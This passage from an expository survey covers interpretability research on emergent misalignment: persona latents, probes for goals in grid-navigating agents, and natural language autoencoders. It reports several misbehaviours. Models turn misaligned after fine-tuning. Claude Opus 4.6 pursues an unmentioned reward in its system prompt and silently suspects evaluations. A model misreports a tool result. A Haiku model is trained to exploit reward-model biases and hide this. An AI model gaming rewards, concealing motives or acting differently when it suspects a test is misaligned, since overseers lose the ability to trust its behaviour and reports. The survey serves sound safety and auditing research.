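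If latent 10 responded differently to identical words from a villain and from a nurse, the label "toxic speech" would be hard to defend. A researcher could also steer the model with latent 10 and ask it about its childhood, friends and hobbies. A persona should give answers that are consistent with each other, whereas a feature for toxic speech might only make each answer nastier. Until someone runs such tests, "promotes villainous answers" is a safer name for latent 10's effect, and "persona" is a plausible explanation of it.

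### Similar features in other models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for equivalents of the toxic persona feature in four open models. They ranked latents by their change in activity, as OpenAI had, but then used written descriptions of the latents to choose 126 candidates for steering. Only 25 of these caused misalignment when steered. Randomly chosen latents from the same ranking almost never did, so the descriptions were informative, even though most of the latents they were used to select had no such effect.

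The closest match to latent 10 was a "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" latent in Gemma 3 27B. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad data. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest latents produced fantasies of being worshipped, strict rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the successful latents don't all represent one "evil persona".

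They also found that a latent's increase in activity did not predict how strongly it would steer the model. Subtracting the latents that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably suppress it. Causing a behaviour and being necessary for it are different causal roles, and latent 10 may be unusual in doing well on both tests.

Two members of the OpenAI team later changed how they selected latents. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimated how much each latent contributed to a misaligned answer:

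contribution ≈ effect per unit of activity × (activity − usual activity)

Suppose latent A is 3 units above its usual activity and each unit adds 0.1 to the log-probability of the answer. Latent B is 1 unit above its usual activity, but each unit adds 0.8. A's activity changes more, but B adds more to the log-probability, 0.8 compared with 0.3.

The researchers compared how much each latent contributed to misaligned and aligned answers in a model trained on inaccurate health information, and did the same for a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same latent ranked first in both comparisons. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent they tested. It was most active on heated political argument and produced aggressive, extreme language, so they called it "provocative". This label describes a tone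 rather than a character, and a different way of selecting latents had led to a different explanation.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, examined latents that became less active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The latent whose activity fell furthest was most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent. Many other latents could also restore good behaviour, but subtracting them from the original model caused little misalignment. The post therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment from those that protect against it. Both kinds would be relevant to a monitor, but a search limited to features that become more active would find only the drivers.

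### Whether "persona" is the right explanation

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch a model to an evil character. The researchers measured how far each test prompt lay from the bad training data in the original model's activation space. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data received more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. When the researchers instead told models to act evil, the average correlation was −0.08.

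That average combines very different results from four models. In one of them, Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so a prompted persona can show the same pattern. A persona might also appear more strongly in familiar situations. The results are good evidence against a complete change of character, but they don't rule out a persona feature that is more active on some prompts than others.

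*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't assume a persona. Features for bad advice lie close to features for harmful behaviour in activation space, so strengthening one could also strengthen the other. Removing the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%. The closeness of these features could explain how fine-tuning activates a feature like latent 10, but it doesn't settle whether that feature represents a persona.

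Fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to represent characters in general. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked GPT-4o to answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. The share of answers at either end of the scale was 19% before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Repeated answers from the same character also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente think this damage can occur alongside a shift towards a darker character.

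The role of a persona feature may depend on how developers train the model. In Qwen2.5 models, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that training a small set of extra weights on insecure code moved the activations towards a misaligned persona, while training all the weights on the same data moved the activations away from it. A monitor calibrated on models trained with one method could give wrong results for a model trained with another.

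## Reading goals, plans and rewards inside acting models

A feature like latent 10 may change how a model behaves in general, but it doesn't identify the model's goal in a particular task. To identify that goal, researchers need to find a representation of it and distinguish it from other states that involve the same concepts.

### What would count as a goal

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) follows a long tradition in defining a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of possible states. A belief and a desire can have the same content. For example, both of the thermostat's stored numbers were temperatures, and one was a goal only because of how the thermostat used it.

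Suppose a customer asks a travel assistant for the cheapest flight to Rome, and a feature named "low price" is active inside the model. It may be active because the conversation is about fares, because the customer wants to save money, or because the model has just read the word "cheapest". The assistant could meanwhile be aiming for something else, such as selling seats on a particular airline. A representation of the assistant's own goal should meet three conditions:

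- **Persistence:** it lasts as circumstances change. If the cheapest flight sells out, it should go on guiding the choice among the others.
- **Combination with beliefs:** it selects actions together with what the model believes. If the model represents Monday's fare as £90 and Tuesday's as £120, it should book Monday. If a researcher swaps the two fares inside the model, it should book Tuesday.
- **Redirection:** altering it changes what the model pursues. If a researcher changes the target from "cheapest" to "fastest", the assistant should start booking the fastest flights, and not only to Rome.

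Goldstein and Levinstein raise persistence as an issue for beliefs too, because a representation may not count as a belief if it doesn't guide behaviour consistently across prompts.

A feature for the topic of fares would not redirect the assistant, but one for the customer's goal or for the instruction might meet all three conditions if the assistant is obedient. Emotion vectors were similarly ambiguous because they responded to Kyle's desperation as well as the assistant's. To separate the assistant's own goal from the others, researchers need cases where the model reads about one aim and pursues another.

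Redirection works in at least one small network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified 11 channels that track the cheese's position in a network that seeks cheese in mazes. Raising their activity near another square drew the network there. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track it. The edit may have changed the network's goal, or it may have changed only where the network represents the cheese.

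### An agent that navigates grids

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its position and a goal square, and moved one square at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and in layout from open rooms to mazes.

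The researchers reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of this significantly affected performance, so the model wasn't relying on incidental layout details. They then added a key, and when a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always override this association.

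Next, they trained probes to identify what was in each square from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. On 11 × 11 grids, a small neural network got 75.7% of squares right and a linear probe only 39.1%, so the model doesn't seem to store the map along simple directions. The decoded goal was on average less than two squares from the real one, even on the largest grids. When the activations came from the end of the reasoning instead, overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

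Another probe read the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use earlier moves to predict later ones. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Longer plans were easier to read before reasoning than afterwards, but even then the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get them right 0.1% of the time, but a route often continues in the same direction, so that baseline is easy to beat.

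The researchers worked out the best moves on the decoded map, and the model's move was one of them 82.5% of the time. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, as we would expect if the model were pursuing the goal with an imprecise map. However, some of these matches would occur by chance, because there are only four moves and two of them are often equally good. The model's moves also matched the best moves on the real grid slightly more often, about 87% of the time.

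Redirecting the model was much harder. Copying in activations from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else changed the model's moves only when done at every layer at once, and only at the tokens for the grid or the token just before the move. Changing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had decoded the map had no effect.

The study therefore shows persistence in the model's behaviour, and gives correlational evidence that the model combines its goal with a map. But the probe finds the position of the goal square, which is a belief about the grid. A model told to avoid that square would also need to represent its position.

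### When actions depart from beliefs

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the same model's actions depart from its beliefs. The task was a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door, and the data covered 3,194 moves. The researchers trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also asked the model questions about the grid. They estimated what the model values by finding the state scores that best explained its moves.

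The belief-action gap combines the probes' readings with these values:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move taken

Suppose the probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is at A and a 20% chance that it is at B. Moving up leads to a state worth 3 if the agent is at A and 1 if it is at B, while moving right leads to a state worth 2 in either case. Moving up is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 on average and moving right is worth 2, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 0.6.

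The average gap between the model's actions and its beliefs was 0.467 when it had to choose without reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. Reasoning seems to bring actions closer to beliefs, even though the beliefs became harder to read. On states outside the training data, the share of decoded positions within one square of the truth fell from 95.5% to 60.8%.

The two changes may be connected. If A and B were equally likely in the example, both moves would be worth 2 and the gap would disappear, so a less certain belief can shrink the gap even if the choice of move doesn't improve. The estimated values are also weak predictors. They correctly predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing.

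The gap measures the size of a departure, not how often one happens. In three clearer cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked the way and moved into the wall anyway. The researchers also tracked which move the model favoured as its reasoning went on. Across 682 changes of preference, the accuracy of its answers to six questions about the grid changed only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. Most changes of preference don't seem to come from a change in the model's beliefs about the grid.

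Editing the reasoning text strongly affected the model's choice. When the researchers paired one grid with reasoning written for another, the model gave the other grid's move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and the original move at most 0.17. Adding one sentence in favour of the second-choice move made the model switch every time when its probability for its eventual move was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more.

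Editing activations had much less effect. When the researchers steered the last 12 tokens of the reasoning towards a chosen move, the model made that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as with a random direction. Replacing the whole activation at those tokens produced the chosen move 20.8% of the time. These experiments address the combination of values with beliefs, but the edits targeted the next move, so they don't test whether changing a goal redirects the model.

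### Goals that a model looks up again

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success with redirection. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B ordered lists of two to four programming tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens, whose outputs encode the next task. Copying these outputs from a Python program into a C++ one made the model write the same operation in C++ about 87% of the time on average. The encoding appeared several tokens before the code for a task began and stayed recognisable while the model wrote that code.

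The researchers argue that the model keeps looking up the task list and comparing it with the code so far, rather than carrying this encoding from token to token. When they made a larger set of 250 heads read a different list partway through, the model switched to that list's next task about 94% of the time. They also copied in the heads' record of progress from a program that had completed one more task. The model then skipped that task 57% of the time, compared with about 3% with random heads.

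Whether this counts as persistence depends on the theory. Some accounts of intention require a single state that lasts until the agent has finished, while others allow the agent to retrieve its goal when needed. On the second view, the encoding meets all three conditions. But the goal here is also the instruction, and the main experiments can't distinguish the two because the model pursues only things on a list.

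### Natural language autoencoders

In these experiments, researchers knew in advance what to look for, such as a goal square or a task list, but they don't know this when a goal is hidden. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that describes an activation in ordinary English without a list of candidates.

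A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only this text and produces an activation ĥ. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ. The usual measure of success is

share of variation recovered = 1 − (average error ÷ average error from always guessing the mean activation)

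If the two errors are 0.3 and 1, the share is 0.7. For three Claude models, it was between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description scores well when the reconstructor can use it to rebuild the activation, so the score doesn't depend on human labels as it would for a "reward" probe. The text is readable because the researchers first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about at some point in a text. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to that style, so some of what it writes may reflect these summaries.

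### Why a description that rebuilds well can be false

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description with two parts: a state is active on words like "sorry", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to rebuild the activation. A false claim about the state's purpose would affect the score only if it changed the rebuilt activation, so it could score as well as the true one.

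A false claim can even improve the reconstruction. Suppose h is (4, 3) and an accurate description leads to (4, 2), an error of 1. If adding the name of a king whom the text never mentions leads to (4, 3), the error falls to 0. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this when they deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the text's subject did more harm than deleting unrelated false claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in open models, unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour.

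Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to judge which of several descriptions best fitted an activation. The activation's own description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than versions with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, in a test with 35 cases where chance was 50%. These were claims about the text, which anyone can check, whereas claims about what a model intends are much harder to check.

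Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims with a short final training phase that rewarded claims a judge could verify. But none of their changes helped to identify whether a misleading hint had caused a model's mistake, which is closer to explaining why a model acted as it did.

### Changing "reward" to "penalty"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. In one experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but a line of code in the system prompt defined a reward for even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but when the line was present it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned both the reward and a suspicion that this was a test.

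The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at the token that closes the reward code, so that the edited text described even numbers as penalised. They put the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and steered the model with the difference at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when steered with a random direction. Every answer was still a number, so the steering hadn't just made its output incoherent.

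An earlier edit changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" about half the time, but it could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. The reward edit is more convincing because it replaced only the word for reward and still changed the choice of number.

Plans like the one for the rhyme may also be less common than they look. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion encoded information at the line break that was compatible with a plan, but did not use it there.

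Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reward edit as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about what earns a reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might instead represent the task's instructions or a disposition towards a certain output. Parasite features are another reason for caution, because an edit can work through a link the model doesn't normally use. Researchers could test the belief interpretation by adding the same direction to a prompt that rewards odd numbers. Odd answers should become less common if the direction changes the belief about reward, but not if it only promotes odd answers.

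Even if the belief interpretation is right, the edit changes the model's belief about what earns a reward, not any goal of earning one. The result is therefore good evidence that changing a belief can redirect the model's behavior, but only indirect evidence of a goal that combines with that belief. The model did pursue something other than the user's request, but it may have treated the reward code as another instruction. There is little evidence that any such goal persists. Larger rewards made even answers more frequent, as we would expect from a model that seeks reward, but small changes to the prompt also affected the result, which did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

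### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

The verbalizer's descriptions also showed signs of suspicion when the model voiced none. To measure how common this was, the researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and had another model check the verbalizer's descriptions for those tokens. They counted a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions indicated awareness of an evaluation.

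Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports a suspicion rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never voiced suspicion. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and the model voiced no suspicion on 7 of those 10.

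These figures don't show how strongly the model suspects a test. If each of the 50 sampled tokens had an independent 1-in-200 chance of a positive description, 22% of transcripts would count. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, at least there. The measure can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, it found less than the model stated openly, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

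Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the rate changed as expected. Steering towards awareness of testing raised it on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within the noise. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have responded the same way. The topic of a conversation can also cause false alarms, as it did for deception probes. The measure flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, and both were about designing evaluations.

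A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a belief, so these checks don't test any of the conditions for a goal. The suspicion still matters when looking for goals, because a model with a hidden goal might behave well only when it suspects a test.

Other methods sometimes support the verbalizer's descriptions of a model's reasoning. In one case, Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the output of a tool that had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, and a separate analysis of which features influenced the answer supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

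Anthropic also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal this. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor with the autoencoder uncovered the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors without it.

To succeed, the auditor had to show that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon. A model could have that knowledge without having a goal of exploiting the biases. A redirection test would remove the biases from the description, steer the model with the difference between the original and edited versions, and check whether the model stops adding chocolate to every recipe.
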